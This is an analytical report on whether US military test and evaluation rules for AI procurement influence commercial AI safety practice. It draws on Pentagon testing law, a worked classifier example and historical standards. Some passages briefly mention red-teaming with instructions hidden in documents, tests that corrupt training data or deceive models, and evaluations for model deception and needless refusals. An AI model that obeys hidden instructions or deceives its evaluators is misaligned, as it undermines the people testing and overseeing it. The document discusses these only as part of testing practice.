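# Whether defense test and evaluation standards shape commercial AI safety practice

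## Military testing and commercial AI safety: the background

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the military term for running trials of a system and judging from the results whether it works and is fit for use. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, radios and ammunition this way before buying them in quantity. They now also buy artificial intelligence (AI), much of it from dual-use companies, which sell the same or closely related technology to civilian customers. Those companies have their own safety practices for the products they sell to the public. In the United States, military testing comes into contact with these practices whenever the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) buys AI from a commercial supplier. The testing might change how the supplier treats its civilian products, or the supplier's practices might change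 what the military accepts.

### How the Pentagon tests what it buys

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three types of Pentagon testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, the contractor and the government give engineers feedback on a design before production or deployment begins. In operational testing, government testers use the system in realistic conditions and judge whether it is effective and suitable. In live-fire testing, the government examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

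All of this testing involves verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, software that recognises trucks in daylight, as specified, is of no use to a unit that flies at night.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live-fire testing. The Army, Navy and Air Force plan and conduct the tests through their own test organisations.

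Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after what the Office of Senator Warren (2026) describes as scandals over poor operational testing; the Senate vote was 91 to 5. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) traces the law to the Congressional Military Reform Caucus and to frustration in both parties with the armed services, whose programs had bypassed rigorous operational evaluation. Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the Director independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, can take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense, and may not run developmental testing. The same law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment suits "typical military users".

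A separate chapter of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code sets further conditions for major acquisition programs. The Director must approve the test plan in writing before operational testing starts. The supplier may not help set the evaluation criteria, and its employees may help conduct the test only in roles they would also fill when the system is used in combat. Computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. After the test, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision on full production until Congress's defense committees have that report, but it can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. It can also put a system into use early, in which case the report follows as soon as practicable. GAO found that the capacity of the Director's office for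 oversight shrank with the staff cuts of 2025.

### One classifier, stage by stage

Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to speed up the analysis of drone video, bought commercial computer vision software. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), its staff searched the military's databases of existing requirements for needs that such software could meet. A simplified, invented version of that purchase shows what testing requires of a supplier. Suppose a company sells software that recognises vehicles in warehouse yards, and the Army wants it to pick out military trucks in drone footage.

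During developmental testing, engineers measure how often the classifier is right. Two standard measures are precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Suppose the test footage contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks, and the classifier flags 120 vehicles, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90/120, or 75%, and recall is 90/100, or 90%. The classifier has mislabeled 30 civilian vehicles as military and missed 10 military trucks. The company can make the software flag vehicles more readily so that it misses fewer trucks, but it will usually mislabel more civilian vehicles.

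A model's test scores mean little if the company has already seen the test images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI, therefore divides the data into four sets. The company trains the model on one set and tunes it on another. The company and the testers share the third set so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth set from the company. No image in this set may appear in the other three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones.

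Operational testing then puts the classifier on the drone and has ordinary soldiers use it. Testers check whether the soldiers can predict its behaviour, notice when it goes wrong and react in time. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) gives the hard case of a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI benchmarks, and so has a commercial interest in more testing. But the worry is widely shared. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also cautioned that technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

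For AI, live-fire testing under the manual means that testers try to corrupt the training data, deceive the model or extract information from it. Once the classifier is in service, they also watch for data drift, a gradual change in the incoming images that can make an accurate model inaccurate, and support the ability to revert to an earlier version.

To do this well, testers need detailed information from the company, so the manual directs them to seek contract terms that give access to training data, trained parameters and training methods. It also calls for model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that companies may treat model details and artificially generated training data as intellectual property. It suggests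 inviting bids with different levels of disclosure, so that a program can weigh the price of information against the extra testing it would need without that information. It also recommends instruments that record how a model reaches its decisions. Test scores alone may not reveal that a classifier has learned to recognise dirt roads instead of trucks if every truck in the test is on a dirt road.

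As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes generative AI (the type of system behind chatbots) until testing procedures mature. The guidebook is guidance that Pentagon programs are generally free to ignore. Other instruments, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons and the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, add further expectations.

### What commercial developers do

Commercial AI safety practice is what developers do to find and limit harm from products they sell to the public. In 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most elaborate safety practices.

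Commercial AI safety practice is based on model evaluations, in which a developer gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. Developers look for dangerous knowledge, deception, readiness to help with crime, and needless refusals of harmless requests. Callahan reports that Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, evaluated leading language models on foreign policy using national security scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India, a bias that a single accuracy score would not have shown.

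In red-teaming, a less orderly kind of test, testers act as attackers and try to make the model break its rules through trick questions, false pretexts or instructions hidden in a document. When releasing a model, the developer usually publishes a system card that describes the tests, their results, the known weaknesses and the safeguards.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for successive models. It lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and specifies in advance which safeguards should follow if tests show that a model has them. A usage policy applies to customers. It lists what they may not do with the product, and the developer can suspend customers who violate it.

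### Who judges, and what follows a failure

Military testers and commercial developers use many of the same techniques, but differ more in who has the authority to judge the results. For a major weapon program, Congress bars the supplier's staff from the operational test and requires an opinion from an official with no responsibility for buying the weapon. A commercial developer in the United States chooses most of its own tests, runs most of them and decides whether the results permit release. At some companies, outside evaluators take part on terms agreed with the developer.

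A failed test also has different consequences in the two fields. A developer that finds a serious fault before release can retrain the model, add filters, restrict access, delay the launch, or release the model and disclose the weakness. Most frontier models run on servers the developer controls, so it can also change them after launch, which a missile manufacturer can seldom do cheaply.

The Pentagon may still buy a system that fails an operational test, though GAO says such failures usually lead to higher costs, delays and reduced capability. By then, an evaluator outside both the supplier and the buying program has reported the failure in writing to the committees that oversee defense spending. In contrast, AI developers write their own system cards.

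For AI, the gap is narrower than this comparison suggests, because the strictest rules apply to major programs and a software licence rarely counts as one. How much of the military process applies to a supplier depends heavily on how the Pentagon buys the software.

### Three ways a requirement can reach a supplier

The military can negotiate an ordinary contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that this route gives agencies the most room under the federal acquisition rules to set their own terms on data, transparency and use. It is slow, though, and agencies often avoid it for AI. In the hypothetical case above, the Army could write access to the training data into the contract. If it bought the whole drone from a large defense firm, it could add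 a flow-down clause, which would oblige the firm to impose that requirement on its subcontractors, including the classifier company. Such clauses can extend to commercial goods. According to PolicyRisk's *Feds Launch 'Revolutionary' Paperwork Revolution*, a summary of proposed federal rules, privacy clauses would flow down to commercial subcontracts.

In a commercial-item purchase, by contrast, the government starts from the terms the market already offers. The rules are in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The rewritten text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products when these meet their needs and, as far as practicable, to let the supplier use its existing quality system for inspection and testing before delivery. Agencies generally must not demand technical information about commercial software that the supplier does not customarily give the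 public. Reliance on the supplier's quality system predates the rewrite. The regulation's *12.208 Contract quality assurance* (2026), which preserves the earlier wording, treats that system as a substitute for government testing before acceptance.

The Army could still run its own trials after delivery, but with much less information. If the classifier company doesn't give its training data to any warehouse customer, it has a strong argument for refusing the Army's testers too. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026) made the new text binding on Pentagon contracting officers from 1 February 2026. Once the Pentagon has bought an item under Part 12, the deviation also generally requires it to use Part 12 for later purchases of that item, unless the head of the contracting office determines in writing that the procedure was, or has become, inappropriate.

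An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract, used mostly for research and prototypes, that is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the parties write nearly all the terms themselves. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the Pentagon used this route in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The flexibility can allow an agency to secure broad rights or a company to add restrictions. An agreement of this type could contain demanding test requirements or none.

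### Three possible answers, and a test

Defense requirements may improve commercial practice. The classifier company might build a monitoring system and a hidden test set because the Army insists on them, then find it cheaper to run one process for all its customers than two. Economists would call this a spillover, in which a practice required in one market spreads to another where nobody required it.

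Commercial norms may instead lower defense testing standards. For example, the Army might buy a product under the standard licence, accept the company's own test results and never see the training data. But commercial influence need not lower standards. GAO studied leading companies that test in short cycles with constant user feedback, and has urged the Pentagon to copy them.

Military standards might instead have little effect on the company's commercial practice. The company might keep a separate military version of its product, with its own staff and paperwork, and treat its warehouse customers exactly as before. The answer may differ between companies, or between practices within the same company.

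Similarities between military and commercial AI testing are poor evidence that defense standards shaped commercial practice. The same technical problems can lead both sides to the same practice, and either side can borrow from the other. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises what American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on for military AI. Their recommendations include continual testing and attention to the known limits of language models, which any careful civilian developer would also recognise. They also advise governments to coordinate military testing with civilian standards.

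A practice therefore counts as carried over from defense only if it appears in a civilian product and would probably not be there without the defense requirement. Model cards generally don't qualify, because commercial developers were publishing them years before the Pentagon's manual called for them. The hidden test set could qualify, but only if the company keeps using it for the warehouse product and there is good reason to think it would not have adopted one anyway. For example, the company might have started using it only after the Army's contract, while comparable firms without military customers still don't use one.

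## The arguments for influence in each direction

### How a military buyer could raise civilian practice

The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the US government. Axios argued in *AI policy's new power center* (March 2026) that the requirements for winning Pentagon contracts can therefore become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. No law applies those requirements to civilian sales, so their influence there would be indirect.

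The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk during a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its model. Companies had to stop using Claude in work tied directly to the department. Anthropic's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers, from pharmaceutical to financial technology companies, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. A Pentagon decision can evidently move civilian customers quickly, but the Pentagon wanted fewer limits in this case, and the same buying power could push companies towards more testing or less. Tillipman (2026) also points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts bind only the parties who sign them, so any effect on other companies would have to come through the market.

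Governments can use procurement to influence a product while engineers are still designing it. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, makes this argument in *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an essay published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Engineers choose the training data, software architecture, test methods and means of human oversight early, and changing them later is difficult and expensive. Allenhöfer argues that a government that wants to influence those choices should put its requirements in the tender, before it awards the contract.

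Allenhöfer proposes breaking compliance with the law of war down into criteria that testers can verify, and making it a condition of entry. Bidders would earn extra points for qualities such as robustness, traceability and ease of audit. The contract would then require the supplier to accept new reviews whenever an update substantially altered the system, and to make changes if necessary.

For the vehicle classifier from the previous section, the Army might award points for a log of the image features behind each label. The company would then have a reason to build the log into the core of the software, and the warehouse version might include it too. That last step goes beyond the Lieber Institute essay, in which Allenhöfer expects common purchasing criteria to spread through defense companies' international portfolios, which means from one country's army to another's. Allenhöfer also warns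 that if governments reward mainly price, delivery dates and technical performance, companies that invest in careful development will lose business to those that don't.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar claim about the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It expects the act's AI security requirements to give suppliers a market incentive to design for security from the start, and it expects the act's model assessments to set precedents. The group lobbied for the security provision and gives no example of a civilian product that has changed.

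### One product or two

The economic part of the argument comes from research on European regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels Effect" for companies' tendency to follow European Union rules even where they don't have to. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists the theory's five conditions. The market must be big enough to attract companies, the regulator must be able to write and enforce rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Demand must not fall much in response to the rules, and it must be impractical or uneconomic to make separate compliant and ordinary versions of the product.

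*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the last condition to AI. A company that has already paid to make a compliant product for Europe can often sell it elsewhere at little extra cost, whereas a second version needs its own engineering and upkeep. A second version can be expensive if the rule affects the training data, because the company may have to train two models, but it costs little if the rule affects only a setting or a screen. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce its Autopilot functions in Europe after the rules there changed, and didn't change its cars elsewhere.

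Unlike a regulator, a military buyer can excuse a single supplier from its own tests. Suppose the Army contract would bring the classifier company $12 million in profit, before the cost of meeting the Army's test standard. Meeting the standard would cost $4 million in test data, instruments, documents and staff time.

The company could test its whole product line to the military standard. Each new warehouse version would also have to wait for the tests. If the wait is two months and each month of delay loses $1 million in warehouse profit, the company earns 12 − 4 − 2 = $6 million from the contract.

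The company could instead keep a separate government version at an extra cost of $3 million. Warehouse customers would get their updates on time, and the company would earn 12 − 4 − 3 = $5 million.

Or it could offer the ordinary product and ask the Army to waive the tests. It keeps the full $12 million if the Army agrees, but otherwise it earns nothing, because it loses the contract to a competitor that has done the tests. If the chance of a waiver is *p*, the expected profit is 12*p* million dollars, which exceeds $6 million once *p* is above 50%.

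| Change to the example | Whole line tested | Separate version | Asking for a waiver pays best if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Tests delay warehouse releases by four months | $4 million | $5 million | 42% |
| Meeting the standard costs $8 million | $2 million | $1 million | 17% |
| A separate version costs only $0.5 million | $6 million | $7.5 million | 63% |

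The cost of meeting the standard does not affect whether a company makes one product or two, because the company pays it either way. That choice depends on whether delaying the civilian product costs more than maintaining a second one. A higher compliance cost does make it more attractive to gamble on a waiver. In Bradford's theory, strict rules help a standard spread, but if the buyer often grants waivers, stricter rules may lead more suppliers not to prepare for the tests at all.

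Asking for a waiver is also less risky if the company can still do the tests after a refusal. Suppose the resulting delay would cost a further $2 million. The company would then earn $4 million after a refusal instead of nothing, so asking would be worthwhile at any chance of approval above 25%.

If warehouse profits were ten times as large, a two-month delay would cost $20 million, more than the whole contract is worth, and the company would not hold back its civilian releases for the Army. If the tests ran alongside normal development without delaying any releases, testing the whole line would earn $8 million, far more than the separate version. A hidden test set or a monitoring tool is therefore more likely to spread to commercial practice than a long field trial, especially at companies that earn most of their revenue from civilian sales. Civilian customers might also pay more for a product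 that has passed military tests. In the four-month case, just over $1 million of extra warehouse profit would make the single product line the better choice again.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, describes a new Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements. Many suppliers may not need a waiver because, according to Washington Technology, federal agencies most often buy AI through commercial-item purchases.

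Evidence from Europe on the one-product argument is mixed, even though the EU's rules are law. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes companies that redesigned only their European services or made special European versions. It also cites an analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide, which found that nearly half of those mentioning the EU's AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But a company can mention the Act without changing the products it sells where the Act does not apply.

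### Why thresholds might fall instead

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, expect standards to fall, first in the military and then in civilian life. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the AI industry. They begin their argument with nuclear power.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, was one of the founders of formal risk analysis. In his scheme, engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Society, through elected representatives and regulators, then sets a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target far below that limit.

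Engineers can translate such a threshold into a requirement for a particular piece of equipment. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a protective device may fail between 1 and 10 times in every 100 times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, follows the same approach. Programs must eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and compare the remaining risk with defined levels of acceptable risk.

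According to Khlaaf and Myers West, no legislature or regulator has made a comparable decision for AI, and developers have instead used their own methods and given them borrowed names. Khlaaf and Myers West examine three of these names.

In engineering, "safety" means that a system poses no more than a tolerable risk to people, the environment or critical assets in a particular use. AI developers often use the word to mean alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intend) or the absence of dangerous capabilities. A classifier could be safe in both of these senses and still mistake a farmer's truck for a military one in fog.

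A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Someone else sets the threshold beforehand, and the safety case must show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set the threshold. They also object to developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the claims include no number and don't define catastrophe.

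In computer security, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it now means trying to make a model misbehave and then adjusting its safeguards. The paper suggests that the nearest military equivalent is boundary testing, in which testers run a system at the limits of the conditions it must handle. Boundary testing requires a description of those conditions, which a general-purpose model usually lacks. The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

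The argument extends to what the military will accept, because officials who manage risk hear familiar terms and may conclude that a product meets the familiar standards. Talk of an arms race with China also makes delay look more dangerous than failure. The paper's main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to determine how to evaluate generative AI. It adopted the developers' approach of testing general capabilities, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. The paper also criticises Israeli forces for using language models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that such models performed poorly in Arabic. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* raises a related concern about a defense policy bill that would have rolled back requirements to test contractors'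 promises.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military standards set precedents for civilian safety-critical systems. If armed forces become used to unreliable AI, the same tolerance may spread to policing, energy and border control.

The account of the changed vocabulary is the best supported, since anyone can compare the definitions. The evidence on military thresholds is thinner. It shows the Pentagon trying a different method of evaluation, not accepting a higher failure rate, and the authors also quote the Navy's chief information officer advising against commercial language models for operational use. The claim that military standards influence civilian ones has the weakest support. The authors cite only a 2018 presentation for it, "Nato use of civil standards", and the title suggests borrowing in the opposite direction. Their forecast also concerns power grids and police forces more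 than consumer chatbots, so it could come true without changing what a frontier developer does before releasing a product to the public.

In a later statement, Khlaaf said that generative AI is often around 50% accurate, far below what defense has long required. The figure is not tied to a specific task, so it is hard to compare with a safety integrity level.

### Replies to the falling-threshold argument

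Risk thresholds for reactors and aircraft depend on knowing what the machine is for and how often it runs. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. There is no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour for a model that writes poems, code and legal letters.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* why risk from these models is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to draw on, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to foresee them all. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Companies would also be tempted to produce low estimates. Koessler et al. therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability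 thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. They recommend basing actual decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of a model's abilities are more reliable than estimates of the harm it will do.

Making this reply means conceding a good deal. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled tool and regulators are the most legitimate people to set them. They also found that companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause great harm and to neglect how likely that harm was.

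*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is similarly divided. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and fit them badly, but developers' newer practices may also undermine established risk management. One such practice is assessing "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds compared with some baseline. Each developer picks its own baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. If every release adds a little risk compared with the one before, the total can grow large even though each increase seems acceptable. Commercial standards could decline this way without any military customer, so a decline would not by itself be evidence of military influence.

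The objection about general-purpose models is strongest for a public chatbot and much weaker once the Army assigns a model to a defined job. If the job is to find military trucks in drone footage, testers can count the errors per thousand vehicles, and someone with the proper authority can decide how many errors are acceptable.

Defenders of commercial practice could also argue that a widely used commercial product may be better tested than a military one that has passed a formal trial. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a product with more users yields more data with which to improve it. Wider use also helps to expose rare faults. If the classifier fails badly on one image in 100,000, an Army trial with 2,000 images has about a 2% chance of encountering the fault even once, whereas warehouse customers who process a million images a day will encounter it about ten times daily.

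How far this helps the Army depends on whether its systems have the same faults. Mass use is good at finding both frequent and rare faults in ordinary conditions, but it is poor at finding those an enemy would provoke, because trucks in a warehouse yard aren't draped in camouflage nets and nobody jams the camera's signal. Customers must also notice a fault and report it, and many will correct the label and carry on. Khlaaf and Myers West add that sharing models between commercial and military systems gives attackers more ways in.

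The remaining objection is that people die when equipment arrives late. The Pentagon made this argument in general terms in its January 2026 strategy, which Tillipman quotes: the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green 2026) likewise presents the Pentagon's policy of looking first for commercial products as a way to get critical capabilities to troops faster.

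Suppose a system that warns soldiers of approaching drones would save two lives a month, and full testing would take six months. Waiting would mean 12 deaths that the system could have prevented. Testing first is still better if it would uncover faults that would otherwise kill more than 12 people while the system is in service. An argument for either choice has to count both groups of deaths. Urgently needed systems also still need a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators can set a less strict limit when the benefits are large. A commander could accept a higher failure rate for an urgently needed system, provided someone has measured it.

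### Why little might cross over

Both views above assume a working connection between military and civilian products. One reason to doubt it comes from Khlaaf and Myers West themselves. If safety only has meaning for a particular use, a test designed for one use may be of little value for another. Trials of whether soldiers can rely on a targeting aid under fire reveal almost nothing about whether a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice. The military also wants some of its systems to be lethal, whereas a consumer company would treat lethality as a failure it must prevent.

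This objection doesn't apply to practices that don't depend on the hazard. Keeping test data away from developers and recording changes between versions are good practice for both chatbots and targeting aids. If either field adopts anything from the other, it is more likely to be methods like these than particular tests or pass marks.

Secrecy is a second barrier, since a civilian developer can hardly copy a test it has never seen. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defense out of its survey on the grounds that AI laws often exempt it and governments frequently regulate it through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also sets military uses aside, though it calls them an important part of AI safety governance. The barrier is lower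 for a dual-use company, whose own engineers may know what the military asked for and can apply the general lesson elsewhere without revealing any secret. Outside researchers would then see the new civilian practice but be unable to trace its origin.

Siegmann and Anderljung expect a company that already sells different versions in different markets to keep doing so under a new rule, because it has to upgrade only one of them. They also think European rules are less likely to spread through several kinds of government application, where markets tend to be regional. A supplier with a separate version for classified military networks could similarly upgrade only that version. Almada adds that companies may lobby against a burdensome rule instead of adopting it everywhere. A defense supplier can likewise ask its customer to drop a requirement.

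### Facts that would tell the views apart

Some evidence fits more than one view. A high number of waivers, for example, counts against the idea that military buying improves civilian practice, but it could mean either that commercial norms have displaced military ones or that the two fields have little to do with each other. What the military accepts in place of the waived test is more informative. The table lists what an observer would expect under each view.

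| What to look at | If military buying raises civilian practice | If commercial norms lower standards | If little crosses over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian releases before and after a defense contract | New tests appear after the contract, and similar companies without military customers lack them | No new tests appear, and the supplier's existing ones satisfy the military | Companies with and without military customers change in the same way |
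| The product the military receives | The same model as civilian customers, with shared test results | The same model, with the developer's own evaluations as the main evidence | A separate version with its own staff, tests and records |
| What happens when the military waives a test | Waivers are rare, so suppliers prepare for the tests | Waivers are common, and the developer's results take the place of the military test | Waivers make no difference to the civilian product |
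| Permitted failure rates over time | Civilian limits tighten after military ones do | Military limits loosen first, and civilian regulators then cite them | Military and civilian limits move independently |

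## What earlier defense standards did to civilian industry

The Pentagon set standards for its suppliers, or paid others to write them, long before it bought AI. Two of them, on quality management and software development, spread around the world. Few civilian customers bought products rated above the basic levels of its computer security standard. The space program adopted the Pentagon's system safety standard, but it did not spread much further.

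### Quality management

During the Second World War, bombs sometimes went off inside British munitions factories. The government made suppliers write down their procedures and sent in inspectors to check that workers followed them. According to *Defence Body of Quality Knowledge* (Barlow, Bayley and colleagues, 2016), a guide for newcomers to British defence contracting, this ended the explosions.

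In 1959 the Pentagon made a similar approach a contract requirement with the standard MIL-Q-9858. According to Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858 Quality Program Requirements*, a contractor had to document its quality program. A government representative could review the program and reject it if the procedures did not achieve their objectives. This left government inspectors with less to do, which the trade magazine Quality Digest gives as the main reason other agencies copied the standard. NASA issued its own version in 1962, and a nuclear version followed in 1969.

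The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) traces how MIL-Q-9858, a US military quality standard, influenced civilian industry. NATO adopted its provisions in 1968, and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted NATO's version in 1970. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published BS 5750, which the council calls the first commercial quality management system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew on all of these for its ISO 9000 series in 1987. By 1998 more than 96 countries had adopted the series.

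ISO 9000 requires a company to document the processes that affect quality, keep records of important decisions, and use audits and corrections to improve. It does not specify how good a product must be. The clause on handling goods, for example, requires only methods that prevent damage or deterioration.

Civilian buyers had a practical reason to want such a standard. Each customer used to audit its suppliers separately, and a single certificate could replace many of those visits, according to course notes from the University of Plymouth's *Quality Management and Safety Engineering*. A writer in *Nuclear Engineering International* recalled that in 1987 companies had "audits coming out of their ears".

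American defense contractors had a further reason to adopt ISO 9000. *The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards* (Beckerdite, 1992), a Navy thesis based partly on 25 interviews with quality managers, describes companies looking for export markets as Pentagon budgets fell. They needed ISO 9000 to compete abroad, and one quality system for all customers would be cheaper to run than two. The same reasoning favored a single product line in the previous section, but here the foreign civilian standard was replacing the military one.

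How much credit the military deserves for this success is debatable. Gibbon and Henriksen (2012) argue in *A Standard Fit for Neo-Liberalism* that British governments promoted quality standards in the 1980s to make uncompetitive industries look and perform better, and that the standards' designers took care to keep managers in control of them. Engineers were also writing about quality control before 1959. The documents clearly show where the text of ISO 9000 came from, but they are much weaker evidence that civilian industry would have had no quality standard if the Pentagon had never written one.

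The British ministry began accepting outside ISO certificates from its suppliers in 1991. Barlow and colleagues add that it still doesn't write contracts to the ISO standard alone, because the standard leaves out some of what the ministry needs, which NATO publications supply. The standard that spread to civilian industry was therefore less demanding than the one the military kept using.

### The Capability Maturity Model

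By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was having serious trouble with its software contractors. It turned to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center it funds at Carnegie Mellon University. Druffel (2017) gives the institute's account in *A Technical History of the SEI*.

The institute hired a retiring IBM executive who had led similar work there, and in 1986 it began to define what a well-managed software project looks like. The Air Force then asked for a way to judge whether a contractor could develop software competently. After workshops with experts from the military, defense companies, commercial firms and universities, the institute published a questionnaire and a five-level scale in 1987. A company's level depended on which management practices it followed, such as planning and tracking projects, controlling versions and managing quality. Companies at the lowest level improvised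 each project, while those at the highest used measurements of their own work to keep improving. A fuller version, the Capability Maturity Model for Software, followed in the early 1990s.

Companies could use a confidential assessment to find their own weaknesses. Pentagon buyers used a separate evaluation to choose contractors, monitor them and award incentives, so companies that wanted military software work had good reason to improve their ratings.

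Commercial interest grew quickly. The number of local networks for people working on software processes rose from two in 1992 to about fifty in 1998. The institute later combined several models into one, which banks, carmakers, telecommunications companies and other organisations in 74 countries have used. Druffel quotes the management scholar Thomas Davenport, who wrote in 2005 that the model let buyers compare software providers' processes, and that this helped providers in India and China to grow. Much like the Air Force, a bank hiring an unfamiliar company on another continent had to judge the supplier before there was any software to test.

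Many of the practices came from IBM and Texas Instruments, as Druffel acknowledges, not from the military. The Pentagon paid for somebody to collect and organise them into a standard, and its contracts gave commercial firms a reason to adopt them.

It is harder to say how much the software improved. The institute reports productivity gains of 25% or more, but these come from organisations that chose to adopt its methods and may already have been better managed. Capers Jones, a software researcher whom Druffel also quotes, thought the model had generally helped large organisations but had created a few problems.

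### The Orange Book

In 1970 the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to process classified information on a mainframe that people without security clearances would also use. A panel of experts had already concluded that no computer of the time could do this safely. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) describes the long effort to solve this problem. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before it was published and later led Microsoft's program for secure software development.

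During the 1970s the Pentagon funded research into its own secure computers. Late in the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria and rate the products that commercial vendors were already selling. The criteria appeared in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the color of the cover. A center within the National Security Agency evaluated the products.

The ratings depended on a distinction between two kinds of access control. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory control, the system labels the file as secret, and not even the owner can copy its contents into a file that an uncleared colleague can open. The table lists the classes from weakest to strongest. The totals are sums of Lipner's yearly counts and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

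| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter discretionary control, with a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, and mandatory control | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control built into a structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A protective core small enough to analyse and test fully | 5 |
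| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The center expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory control. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

Vendors and evaluators soon disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the lower rating to a missing control, which would have stopped new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. A competing product had the control and received C2.

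Other disputes had no such clear answer. The Orange Book required controls over "named objects", and the two sides argued over whether that included the channels through which programs exchange messages. In an online forum that the center set up, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required little at those levels. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers never used.

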